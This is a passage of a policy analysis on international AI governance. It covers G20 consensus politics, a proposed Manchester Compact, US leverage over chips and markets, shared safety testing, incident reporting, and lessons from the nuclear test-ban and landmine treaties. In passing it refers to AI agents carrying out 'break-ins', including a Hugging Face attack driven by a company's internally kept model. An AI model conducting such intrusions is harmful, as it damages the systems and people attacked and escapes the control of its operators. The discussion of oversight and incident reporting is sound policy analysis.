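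The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can keep a new institution out of the leaders' statement, and Canada or Britain can block a sentence that condemns international oversight. The wording matters most to Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. If the leaders agree in Miami that the group should create no AI institutions, opponents of the Manchester Compact could quote that agreement throughout that year.

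### Whether an agreement could work without the United States

An agreement to limit the most capable models would almost certainly fail without the United States. American companies lead the field, most AI chips are in the country, and China would have little reason to stop while its main rival continued. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would find it hard to refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them, because all four depend on the United States for their defense, the Dutch company ASML's machines contain American parts, and the suppliers would lose many of their best customers.

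Other countries have more influence over which models companies can sell. Kratsios said in New Delhi that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. If the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and India all required the same safety tests, American companies would probably run them to keep those customers. The companies depend on these users less than their number suggests, because many people use free versions. Rules on sales would also not cover models that companies keep for themselves, including the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

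Washington could retaliate with tariffs or restrict the supply of chips, which would hurt countries building data centers around American technology. Washington already pressures Europe. In April Helberg told an audience in Brussels that EU rules were driving American companies away and leaving Europe with a technology gap it could not close for years. A large group of countries could resist such pressure better than the EU alone, but only if its members stayed united when Washington offered some of them a better deal.

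Reporting incidents would be easier. If Australia, Germany and France sent records of every AI break-in to one office, investigators could look for common patterns and warn other countries without needing permission from the government where the developer was based. They would still depend on companies for the agents' transcripts, so finding out why a break-in happened might take much longer than finding out what happened.

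The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never formally taken effect. Its members still built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The United States had signed the treaty and helped pay for the network, so the precedent shows that countries can build such a system without American ratification, but not that they can do it without any American help.

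The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, but more than 160 countries did, and most of them destroyed their stockpiles. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted mines to defend themselves. An AI agreement without the United States could lose members the same way if it asked them to give up capabilities that a hostile neighbor kept. Shared tests and incident reports would probably last longer, because members would benefit from them whatever the United States did. A later US president could also join without having to build the system from the beginning.
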